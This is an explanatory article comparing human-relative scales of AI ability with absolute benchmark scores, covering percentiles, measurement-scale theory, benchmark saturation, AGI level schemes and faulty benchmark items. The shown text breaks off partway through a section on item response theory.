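# Human-relative scales of machine intelligence and absolute benchmark scores

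## How does a human-relative scale differ from an absolute score?

Most descriptions of an AI system's ability use either a human-relative scale or an absolute score. A human-relative scale compares the system with people, using levels such as below the ordinary person, equal to an expert, or better than anyone. An absolute score gives a result without reference to people, most often the percentage of test questions the system answered correctly. The same test can produce both, and they can give opposite impressions of the system.

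The test is usually a benchmark, which *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines as one or more datasets together with a metric, adopted by a research community as a shared way to compare methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) uses nearly the same definition and adds that people may take part while the test runs. The metric combines successes and failures on individual items into one number. Accuracy, a common metric, is the share of items the system gets right. A system that answers 460 of 500 items correctly has an accuracy of 92%, and calculating this score doesn't require testing any humans.

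To place a system on a human-relative scale, an evaluator must also give the same test items to people, known as the reference group, whose measured performance is the human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for judging how near AI systems come to human ability in general, recommends testing a large sample of people with the same instructions, response format and tools as the system. The sample should preferably be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. From the group's scores, the evaluator can work out the system's percentile, which is the percentage of the reference group that it outperforms. Schools use the term in the same way. New Learning Online's *Popham on the Types of Test* explains that a pupil at the 90th percentile has done better than 90% of the comparison group.

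A hypothetical system takes three tests, the last of which consists of problems from mathematics olympiads, competitions for exceptionally strong school students.

| Task | System | Median person | Best person | Place among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication | 99% | 60% | 97% | Superhuman |
| Simple reading | 92% | 95% | 100% | Below the median |
| Olympiad problems | 40% | 2% | 90% | Far above the median, below the best |

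Reading is the system's second-best subject by accuracy and the olympiad its worst, but the two swap positions when the system is ranked against people. The system scores 92% in reading, where at least half the reference group did better, and 40% on the olympiad, where the typical person solves one problem in fifty. The average of the three accuracies, 77%, doesn't show how the system compares with people in either subject.

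An accuracy score doesn't show how hard the items were. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, notes that a system scoring 80% is probably better than one scoring 50% on the same test, but that neither is much good if the items are trivially easy. The human columns of the table provide some of the missing information by showing how hard people found each test.

Rank doesn't show how much the system got right. If the best person alive scored 5% on some task, a system that scored 6% would be superhuman and still wrong 94 times in a hundred. Rank also doesn't show the margin, which is two points above the best person for the multiplication result and fifty points below for the olympiad result. The table doesn't give percentiles either. A score of 40% is above the 50th percentile of a group whose median is 2%, but an evaluator would need the full distribution of human scores to tell whether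 it is at the 70th or the 99th. Rank also depends on the comparison group. Among trained contestants with a median of 45%, the same 40% would be below the median.

Burden lists four things "superhuman" can mean: better than the average individual, better than the average expert, better than any human, or better than humanity's combined ability. Here it means better than every human on the task in question. The olympiad result would already qualify under the loosest of Burden's definitions.

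### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced results

Educational testers drew the same distinction in the early 1960s. Their terms for it come from Robert Glaser of the University of Pittsburgh. Fulcher and Svalberg (2013), in *Limited aspects of reality*, quote his 1963 definition, in which criterion-referenced measures depend on "an absolute standard of quality" and norm-referenced measures on "a relative standard".

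During the Second World War, Glaser had tested trainee bomber crews by ranking them, which suited a service with a limited number of places to fill. The testing specialist James Popham, who tells the story in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), illustrates the alternative with a pupil who correctly spells 90% of a sample drawn from a list of 250 hard words. The result means that the pupil has mastered about 90% of the list, but it could put the pupil at the 78th percentile, the 98th or the 30th, depending on how other pupils did. The same test can support both interpretations. In another of Popham's examples, a school district builds a test to check three mathematical skills and some years later draws up tables for comparing pupils, without changing any items.

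An absolute accuracy figure is not necessarily criterion-referenced in Glaser's sense. He used "criterion" to mean performance in a real activity that the tester has described. Fulcher and Svalberg complain that later writers narrowed the word to mean a pass mark. If the reading items in the example fairly sample a well-described body of simple texts, 92% estimates how much of that body the system can handle, but if the test's makers used whatever texts were available, the figure measures little beyond performance on those texts.

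Burden classes ordinary AI benchmarking as norm-referenced, with other AI systems as the norm group. In Burden's view, this is a problem because AI systems do not form a stable population. Leading models are few, costly to train, and continually displaced by new ones. Burden would therefore compare each system with a fixed and sufficient standard, but concedes that this requires a much better understanding of the ability being measured. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of attempts to apply psychological testing to language models, finds that the field has few norms of any kind. Most studies report raw scores without context, borrow human norms that may not fit, or compare whichever models were available.

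Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) note in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that fixed standards for different abilities share no unit. If we measure short-term memory by how many two-digit numbers someone retains and reasoning by levels on a rubric, we can't tell whether retaining seven numbers is more or less impressive than reaching level three. They use the human population to supply a common unit. An absolute score is therefore better for judging whether a system can do a job, but comparing its abilities with one another is hard to do without some human reference.

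### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The two kinds of figure also differ in how much arithmetic they will bear. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by the operations that produce them. An ordinal scale records order and nothing more, as the hardness scale for minerals does. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Celsius is one: the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, yet 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, like length, weight or a simple count. (Below all of these Stevens put the nominal scale, on which numbers are mere names, like those on football shirts.)

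*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains Stevens's rule as using only those statistics that stay the same when we switch between equally legitimate ways of assigning numbers. For example, we can switch lengths from inches to centimetres, or renumber an ordinal scale in any way that keeps the order.

Labels such as "high-human" are ordinal. Suppose a scheme has three labels, which are below-median, high-human and superhuman in ascending order. The example system earns superhuman, below-median and high-human on its three tasks, while a second system earns high-human on all three. To average the labels, an evaluator must first assign them numbers, and any increasing set of numbers is consistent with their order.

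| Numbers given to the three labels | Average of the example system | Average of the second system |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 10 | 4.33 | 2 |
| 1, 5, 6 | 4 | 5 |

The two systems' means are equal in the first row, the first system has the higher mean in the second, and the second system has the higher mean in the third, even though the results are identical. The median label is high-human for both systems in every row, which is why Stevens allows medians and percentiles on ordinal scales but objects to means.

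Stevens admitted that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, and held only that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Statisticians have attacked his classification itself. Velleman and Wilkinson argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that its current use ignores both the classical criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. The reversal in the table occurs whoever is right, because anyone who averages the labels has to choose numbers for them, and in this case that choice determines the winner.

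Accuracy is based on a count of correct answers, and Stevens treats counting as the most basic ratio scale. A system with 80 right answers has twice as many as one with 40, but not necessarily twice the ability. Adding easy items to the test would raise both scores and change their ratio without changing either system. Percentiles have a similar limit. The steps from the 50th to the 60th percentile and from the 89th to the 99th cover equal numbers of people, but the second may take far more skill.

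### Saturation

Glaser turned to absolute standards because ranking had stopped working in some classrooms. These classrooms used programmed instruction, a method of teaching in small steps whose writers revised the material until nearly every pupil succeeded. Scores came so close to perfect that comparing pupils with one another was no longer useful. The same problem, called saturation, occurs in benchmarks as AI systems improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top systems' scores are statistically alike and approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are alike but not approaching the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation.

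Their index compares the spread at the top with the uncertainty of the scores. With s₁ for the best accuracy, s₅ for the fifth best (both as fractions) and n for the number of items:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

S runs from 0 to 1, and values of 0.7 or more count as high saturation. Each of the three invented tests has 10,000 items. If the five best systems score between 98% and 99% on multiplication, S is about 0.71. If they score between 25% and 40% on the olympiad, S is below 0.01 and the test separates them well. If they score between 91% and 92% on reading, S is 0.94, although all five read worse than the median person.

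Akhtar and colleagues therefore stress that reaching human level and saturating a benchmark are separate events. Systems can pass the human baseline while their scores still differ clearly, or have nearly the same scores well below it. The index uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it cannot be used alone to distinguish saturation from stagnation. The researchers put 29 of 60 language benchmarks in the high or very high range, but when they changed how much weight the number of items carries, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, though their order changed little.

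### The harness and the conditions of the test

An absolute score doesn't compare a model with people, but it still depends on how the test was run, including which harness was used. The harness is the software that supplies the model's memory, tools and instructions, acts on the text it produces, and controls when it stops. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* distinguishes the harness, which makes the agent run, from the scaffolding, which is the instructions, tools and format the model works from. Many papers use the two words interchangeably.

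*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. The harness may not explain the whole difference, because results also vary between runs of the same harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that, on a set of hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of them at the median, and so did running the same harness a second time. One run per harness is therefore too little to separate the harness's effect from chance. The experiments did find real effects for particular pairings of model and harness, but the direction of those effects changed with the model.

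The human score in a comparison is just as sensitive to test conditions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 960 questions about images to people and to 20 AI models. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 66.9% right, while people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Thirteen of the models beat the first group and six beat the second, although each model's accuracy was the same in both comparisons. Kang and colleagues also checked 101 reports introducing benchmarks of this type, and 52 gave no human baseline.

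### Moravec's observation

A system's strongest tasks by accuracy can differ from its strongest by human rank, because different tasks are hard for machines and for people. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this point early, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to give computers adult-level performance on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old, which became known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) contrasts multiplying ten-digit numbers, which computers could do in the 1950s, with outlining the cats in a photograph, where software matched people only in the 2010s.

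Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. That leaves the tasks on which humans and machines differ, and a reversal is bound to appear among those. The objection counts against the strong version of the paradox, in which human difficulty predicts machine ease. It counts less strongly against Erdil's more modest claim that the two kinds of difficulty correlate weakly at best.

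Human and machine performance may correlate quite well within a single kind of task. Romero and colleagues cite earlier experiments with addition and anagrams in which measures of an item's difficulty tracked the success of language models. So the invented system and the people it competes with might both fail at longer multiplications. But across tasks, the median person's 60% on multiplication and 95% on reading would not have predicted the system's 99% and 92%.

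## What do the scales from subhuman to superhuman say, and where are their boundaries?

Researchers and companies have drawn up several scales that run from subhuman to superhuman. The same result can get different labels on different scales, because the scales use different groups of people for comparison and different boundaries. The simplest scale has five classes.

| Class | Condition |
|---|---|
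| Optimal | No better performance is possible |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans |
| High-human | Better than most humans |
| Par-human | Similar to most humans |
| Subhuman | Worse than most humans |

The list of five categories seems to come from a general online encyclopedia, which gives no citation for it, rather than from a research paper. *Relative ability*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, credits the same categories to "the other Wiki". *Superintelligent*, a wiki entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that was last edited in 2016, gives a different list, which has no high-human class and splits superhuman into a weak and a strong form.

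### Overlaps and gaps between the five classes

The definition of par-human, "similar to most humans", doesn't specify how close a score must be, so the class can overlap with those above and below it. Suppose 100 people take a reading test on which 20 of them score 80%, 60 score 93% and 20 score 98%. A system that scores 95% beats 80 people and is within two points of 60, so it is both high-human and par-human. A system that scores 91% does worse than 80 people but is still within two points of the same 60, so it is both subhuman and par-human.

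The scales also have gaps. If human scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a system scoring 50% would beat half the people and lose to the other half, so it would be neither better nor worse than most. It wouldn't be similar to most either, because only about one person in 25 would score within two points of it. Such wide spreads may be common. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes performance on most tasks as running from complete inability to world-champion level, with people all along the way, though this is the group's impression rather than a measurement.

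An evaluator could remove both problems by setting the boundaries at stated percentiles, for instance by calling results from the 25th to the 75th percentile par-human. Every result would then belong to exactly one class, but someone would still have to choose the percentiles.

### Superhuman and optimal

"Better than all humans" doesn't specify how often the system has to win. Yudkowsky's "weakly superhuman" class includes a system that beats every human most of the time and most humans every time, so it can occasionally lose to a champion. In *Relative ability*, a superhuman program always wins. In chess, the choice between these definitions changes the date at which programs became superhuman by about a decade. IBM's computer Deep Blue won its match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but lost one of the six games. *Relative ability* describes programs from just before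 1996 as high-human and gives 2006 as an example of superhuman play.

That entry compares a system with its own programmers or operators and uses eight grades instead of five. The lowest grade is "strictly infrahuman", for a system that can do nothing its operators cannot. The "efficient" grade, somewhere above superhuman, means that human advice no longer improves the system's performance. Chess programs reached this point around 2016, when teams of a person and a program began to lose to programs playing alone. The grades don't always come in order. A program that plays far better than any human may still have odd weak spots where a human master can see that its move is wrong, which makes it strongly superhuman but not efficient.

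"Optimal" is the only one of the five classes whose condition doesn't mention people. It is an absolute standard at the top of a human-relative scale, so a program can meet it and still belong to a lower class. For example, most people can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly with a little practice. A perfect program is therefore optimal but no better than ordinary players, and nobody can build a superhuman one.

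The same thing happens on any test where the best person gets full marks. In the invented example from the previous section, the best person scored 100% in reading and 97% in long multiplication. A flawless system would be both optimal and superhuman at multiplication, but in reading it would only tie with the best person. Evaluators also cannot call a system optimal unless someone has worked out the best possible performance. Researchers did this for checkers in 2007, when they established how to play it perfectly from the opening position.

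### Definitions of superintelligence

The classes so far apply to one task at a time, while "superintelligence" compares machines with people across tasks. The statistician I. J. Good used the word "ultraintelligent" in 1965 for a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Taken literally, his definition excludes every machine, because none can far surpass a person who already plays noughts and crosses perfectly. Yudkowsky's definition avoids this problem by requiring a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or at least optimal in each cognitive domain.

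The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines superintelligence more loosely, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every domain of interest. "Almost" allows for exceptions such as noughts and crosses. The boundary is vague because Bostrom doesn't specify how large the excess must be, how many domains can be exceptions, or whether "humans" means typical people or the best ones.

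Bostrom's book also has a table that rates game-playing programs one game at a time. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online guide to the book, summarises the opening chapter as saying that AI was already very good at board games, but that tasks that seem easy to people, such as identifying objects, had turned out to be hard. A superhuman rating in every game on the list would therefore not have met the definition of superintelligence, which requires strength in nearly all other domains too.

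### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed a scale with percentile cut-offs for performance and a separate axis for breadth. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The scale's rows give performance, and its two columns separate narrow systems, built for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples date from September 2023.

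| Level | Condition | Narrow systems, 2023 | General systems, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Online services that hand tasks to human workers |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa | None |
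| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly (a grammar checker), DALL-E 2 (an image generator) | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo (a Go program) | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero and Stockfish (board games) | None |

Morris and colleagues call these placements approximate, and some don't follow from the conditions. Calculator software multiplies better than any human but is at Level 0, because that level means the absence of AI, not weak performance. They put DALL-E 2 at Level 3 because its pictures were better than most people can draw, but the condition for Level 3 refers to the 90th percentile of skilled adults, not to the general population. They also note that DALL-E 2 drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and that it might only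 reach Level 2 in practice because most users couldn't write prompts that brought out its best work.

The scheme also shows how widely definitions of AGI differ. In 2023, two researchers argued that the chatbots of the day were already AGI, a view that fits Level 1. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is closer to Level 4. Morris and colleagues match several other definitions to Level 2.

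### The change of reference group after Level 1

At Level 1, a system is compared with an unskilled human. From Level 2 upward, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so an evaluator would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The size of the step from Level 1 to Level 2 therefore depends on the task. It is small for reading a simple text, because nearly every adult can do this and the median skilled reader is close to the median adult. Few people have trained for mathematics olympiads, and the median contestant is better at the problems than almost everyone else, so the step there is large.

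The invented system scores 40% on the olympiad problems and the typical person scores 2%, so it is high-human on the five-class scale. Its score is below the trained contestants' median of 45%, so it stays at Level 1, which covers everything from systems slightly better than a beginner up to the median contestant. The boundary with Level 2 depends on who counts as skilled. If the evaluator counted everyone who had ever entered a school mathematics competition, the median would probably fall and the same 40% might reach Level 2.

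At the upper end, the comparison group widens from skilled adults to all humans. This change matters less because the best performers are nearly always skilled. However, distinguishing the 99th percentile from the 100th takes a large sample. A system that beats all 50 people in a test group could belong at either Level 4 or Level 5.

Level 5 also covers tasks that no human can do. Morris and colleagues suggest decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals as examples, and argue that a system that could do these tasks would by definition outperform everyone. The label would then give little information about how well the system did the tasks, since any success would beat the human score of zero.

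### How the Levels rate an uneven system

A general system rarely performs at the same level on every task, so Morris and colleagues rate it by the minimum level it reaches on most tasks. A Competent AGI has to match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and it may be Expert or even Superhuman on some. They judged that the leading language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the models Emerging overall.

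"Levels of AGI" does not fix what share of tasks counts as "most". It says the share should probably be very high but below 100%, since people are uneven too, and leaves the exact figure as an open research question. The figure can greatly change a system's rating. A system that is Superhuman on three tasks out of ten, Expert on another three and Emerging on the remaining four would be rated Expert if "most" meant 60%, but Emerging if it meant 90%.

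| Share of tasks required | Overall level |
|---|---|
| 60% or less, but more than 30% | 3, Expert |
| 70% | 1, Emerging |
| 90% | 1, Emerging |

The system reaches Expert or better on 60% of the tasks. It is an Expert AGI if the rule requires 60%, but an Emerging AGI, two levels lower, if the rule requires 70%. A system that is Emerging on all ten tasks would get the same label under the 70% rule. Further progress on the first system's three best tasks would not change its label under either rule.

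Morris and colleagues also suggest showing that a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. Applied strictly, this test would exclude a system for even a few failures, which the rule about most tasks allows. They partly resolve the conflict by treating any failures that testers haven't found as too specialised to matter in practice. That works for obscure tasks, but not for a known failure at something ordinary people find easy.

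They recommend that developers describe the mixture of levels in a system's documentation, so that users and policymakers know about it. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, goes further and rates cognitive abilities separately.

### Generality as a matter of degree

Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. This range is a matter of degree, but their table has only two columns, narrow and general. They expect a car that could drive itself anywhere to count as narrow, which puts it in the same column as AlphaGo, a program for one board game, even though driving involves far more varied situations.

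*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats generality as a matter of degree. It separately grades a system's generality, autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much the system can affect its surroundings) and goal complexity, then combines the four grades into an "agentic profile". The paper includes profiles of AlphaGo, the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5, the language model Claude 3.5 with tools, and Waymo's self-driving cars.

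Grades of breadth can show that one specialised system is broader than another. They also let an evaluator report greater breadth without implying greater skill, which is useful for a chatbot that can attempt almost anything but does much of it badly. However, they require more boundaries than a two-column table, which only separates narrow from general. Someone has to define a boundary between each pair of neighbouring grades, and each boundary raises the same question about which tasks to count.

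Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also have a different purpose from Morris and colleagues. They want to match oversight to the kind of system in use, and the combination of grades matters more for this than any position on a path to AGI. A specialised system that acts without supervision may need closer monitoring than a broad one that only answers questions.

### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI presented a five-level scale without percentiles to its staff in July 2024. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) describes Level 1 as a conversational chatbot and Level 2 as a "Reasoner", a system that solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. Level 3 systems can take actions, Level 4 systems can help with invention, and Level 5 systems can do the work of an entire organisation. OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that the company was at Level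 1 and close to Level 2.

Only Level 2 compares a system with an individual. That comparison is hard to apply because people with doctorates may do little better than other educated adults on basic problems. Levels 3 and 4 name kinds of activity but set no standard of performance, so a system that performs actions poorly might still qualify for Level 3. The levels also assume that abilities arrive in a fixed order. A system that could help with inventions but was unreliable when acting on its own would meet the description of Level 4 but arguably not Level 3.

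Goldman points out that AGI, OpenAI's stated goal, is not on the list. The omission mattered commercially because, under the company's structure at the time, Microsoft's licences covered only technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived. The five levels included no agreed point at which the board would make that decision.

### The OECD's capability indicators

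The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its member countries on economic policy, spent five years developing a set of AI Capability Indicators. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them. There are nine indicators:

- creativity
- knowledge, learning and memory
- language
- manipulation
- metacognition and critical thinking
- problem solving
- robotic intelligence
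- social interaction
- vision

Each domain has its own scale of five levels that lead towards full human equivalence, with the abilities easiest for AI at the bottom and the hardest at the top. A system can therefore be at Level 4 in one domain and Level 2 in another, with no need to average them.

The levels describe what a system can do, not how it ranks in a group. On the OECD's language scale, a Level 3 system reliably interprets and produces correct meanings and shows some problem solving and social reasoning. A Level 4 system also interprets context appropriately, draws on knowledge on the scale of the web, and works in a highly diverse set of languages, including some with little written material. No single person knows that much or speaks so many languages, even though Level 4 is not the top level. The Level 4 description also includes releasing new versions without major changes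 of architecture, which applies only to software. Full human equivalence therefore can't simply mean matching one person on each item.

The OECD measures AI against human abilities because these are relatively fixed over time, so the scale should stay informative while AI changes quickly. This holds only until AI passes the full range of human performance, because the indicators have no level for superhuman ability. A system that did better than everyone in some domain would get the same rating as one that had just reached human equivalence. The ratings go out of date faster than the scale, and those in the OECD's *From PISA to AI* cover systems released up to the end of 2024.

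A later OECD paper applies the indicators to labour policy. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the paper maps the nine domains to occupations and introduces an AI Capability Gap Index as part of a framework for comparing what AI can do with what each job requires.

### AGI and ASI in 2026

Google DeepMind researchers have since defined both ends of the range more strictly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI, or artificial superintelligence, as a system that is superhuman across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. A system like AlphaFold, which is superhuman in a single domain, doesn't qualify as ASI.

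Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with Competent AGI on the Levels, but Competent means the median of skilled adults, while they write of the median performance of today's humans. The invented system from the previous section shows how much this difference matters.

| Result | Five-class scale | Levels of AGI | Against the median person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication, 99% | Superhuman | 5 | Above |
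| Simple reading, 92% | Subhuman, or par-human if three points is "similar" | 1 | Below |
| Olympiad problems, 40% | High-human | 1 | Above |

The system does better than the median person on two of the three tasks but reaches the standard for Competent on only one. Three tasks are far too few to judge generality. The gap between these two counts could be larger on a longer list with many specialised subjects, because the median person has never studied most of them and is easy to beat.

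Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current systems already are. AI Impacts similarly argues that a machine at least as good as a person at every mental skill would be much better at many of them, so it might not look "human-level" at all. The alternative is to call a machine human-level if it is competitive with people overall, even if it is superhuman at some skills and lacks others. *Relative ability* recommends avoiding the term "human-level" because it suggests a humanlike balance of abilities that AI systems are unlikely to have.

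For ASI, Genewein and colleagues require a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do the same work perhaps ten times faster. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010. This standard is far above Level 5 of the Levels, where a system only has to beat each person individually.

Genewein and colleagues fix the technology at 2010 because, unlike the OECD, they treat human performance as something that changes over time. People with better tools, textbooks and education can do more. Without this cutoff, in the extreme case, a group of people could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then using it, so no system could ever pass the test.

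They considered another definition, in which a system counts as an ASI once adding a large group of humans no longer improves its results. This resembles the "efficient" grade in *Relative ability*, applied to nearly all tasks instead of one game. They rejected it partly because people might still improve the results of AI systems well beyond the human level, which would make the threshold much higher.

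Genewein and colleagues keep definitions that leave a wide space between AGI and ASI. A system that matched human experts in a broad range of fields without exceeding them would fall in this space, and so would one that beat every individual at nearly everything but lost to a large research organisation. They acknowledge that expert-level performance in all fields would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they don't divide the space further. They justify the loose boundaries by pointing to an absolute measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages a system's performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight on simpler ones. AGI and ASI are rough regions on that continuous scale, with no exact score separating them.

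## How much does a score mean without a human comparison?

An accuracy score depends on the test as well as the system. The mix of easy and hard items, the number of answer choices, and marking errors can each change the same system's score by many points.

### Item mix

Suppose system A solves 95% of easy items and 30% of hard ones. On a test that is four-fifths easy, it scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 30 = 82%. On a test that is four-fifths hard, it scores 43%. System B solves fewer of the easy items than A but more of the hard ones.

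| | Easy items | Hard items | Test that is four-fifths easy | Test that is four-fifths hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 30% | 82% | 43% |
| System B | 85% | 50% | 78% | 57% |

A leads by 4 points on the first test and trails by 14 on the second. They would tie at about 73% on a test with two easy items for every hard one.

If a test's items are a fair sample of real work, the work determines the mix of easy and hard items. A could answer about 82% of the questions at a help desk where four-fifths are easy. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of whether language-model benchmarks measure what they are meant to, recommends building a representative dataset for the task. This is feasible for a help desk, which has records of past questions. It is much harder for "reasoning" or "mathematics", because nobody has a list of all the problems to sample from, so the test's makers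 must choose the mix themselves.

An evaluator could report scores on easy and hard items separately, but someone would first have to decide which items are hard. That decision could be based on the success rates of humans or of other AI systems.

### Guessing and the top of the scale

On a test with four options per question, a program that picks at random gets about 25%. A standard correction moves that result to zero and leaves a perfect score at 100%:

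corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The formula assumes that a test-taker either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with a chance c of success, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the corrected score. An accuracy of 70% becomes 60% on a four-option test and 40% on a true-or-false test. It stays at about 70% on a test with open answers, where blind guessing almost never works.

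Real test-takers often have partial knowledge. A system that can always rule out two of the four options, but can't choose between the other two, gets 50% and a corrected score of 33%, although it doesn't know a single answer outright. The corrected score can also be negative. If tempting wrong options pull accuracy down to 22%, the corrected score is −4%.

Near the top of the scale, a small difference in accuracy can be a large difference in reliability. A rise from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while a rise from 50% to 51% removes only one in fifty. This matters when a job has many steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. If errors are independent, a 50-step job succeeds 36% of the time at 98% accuracy per step and 61% of the time at 99%.

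### Faulty items and SWE-bench Verified

The comparison between 98% and 99% only works if the answer key is right. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a flawless system scores 98%, and a system that scores 99% must have given some of the same wrong answers as the key.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, has a much larger share of faulty items. Each problem comes from a real bug report in an open-source Python project. The system receives the report and the code, and it passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and removed those they found unfair.

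Many unfair problems remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 82 of the problems (59.4%) had serious flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve.

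| Flaw | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 49 | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions |
| Tests check for things the description leaves out | 26 | The original change fixed three faults, and the description covers one |
| Other | 7 | |

If nobody could solve any of the 82 problems, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, which would leave less than three points of room for improvement rather than 19. The audit did not cover the other 362 problems. Any that o3 solved consistently can't be impossible, but their tests could still be too lenient.

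A system can still score above 84%, because it can pass an unfair test if it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. This is contamination, the presence of test material in the training data. OpenAI also probed Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. A system that passed 400 of the 500 problems, including 31 of the 82 flawed ones, would have solved 369 of the 418 sound ones. Its published score would be 80% and its score on fair problems would be 88%, though the second figure could also include remembered answers.

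OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Leading models' scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task were impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, so models must be passing some of them. Faulty tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it. One likely reason is that some tests accept incomplete fixes. Human reviewers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in an automated review by AI agents.

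Mathematics benchmarks have the same trouble. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12.

A human baseline could help evaluators find faulty items. If expert programmers also fail a problem that looks easy, evaluators have good reason to check its tests. From an absolute score of 81% alone, they can't tell whether the missing 19 points come from the system's mistakes or from errors in the marking.

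### Item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces it to educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. A common version gives the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

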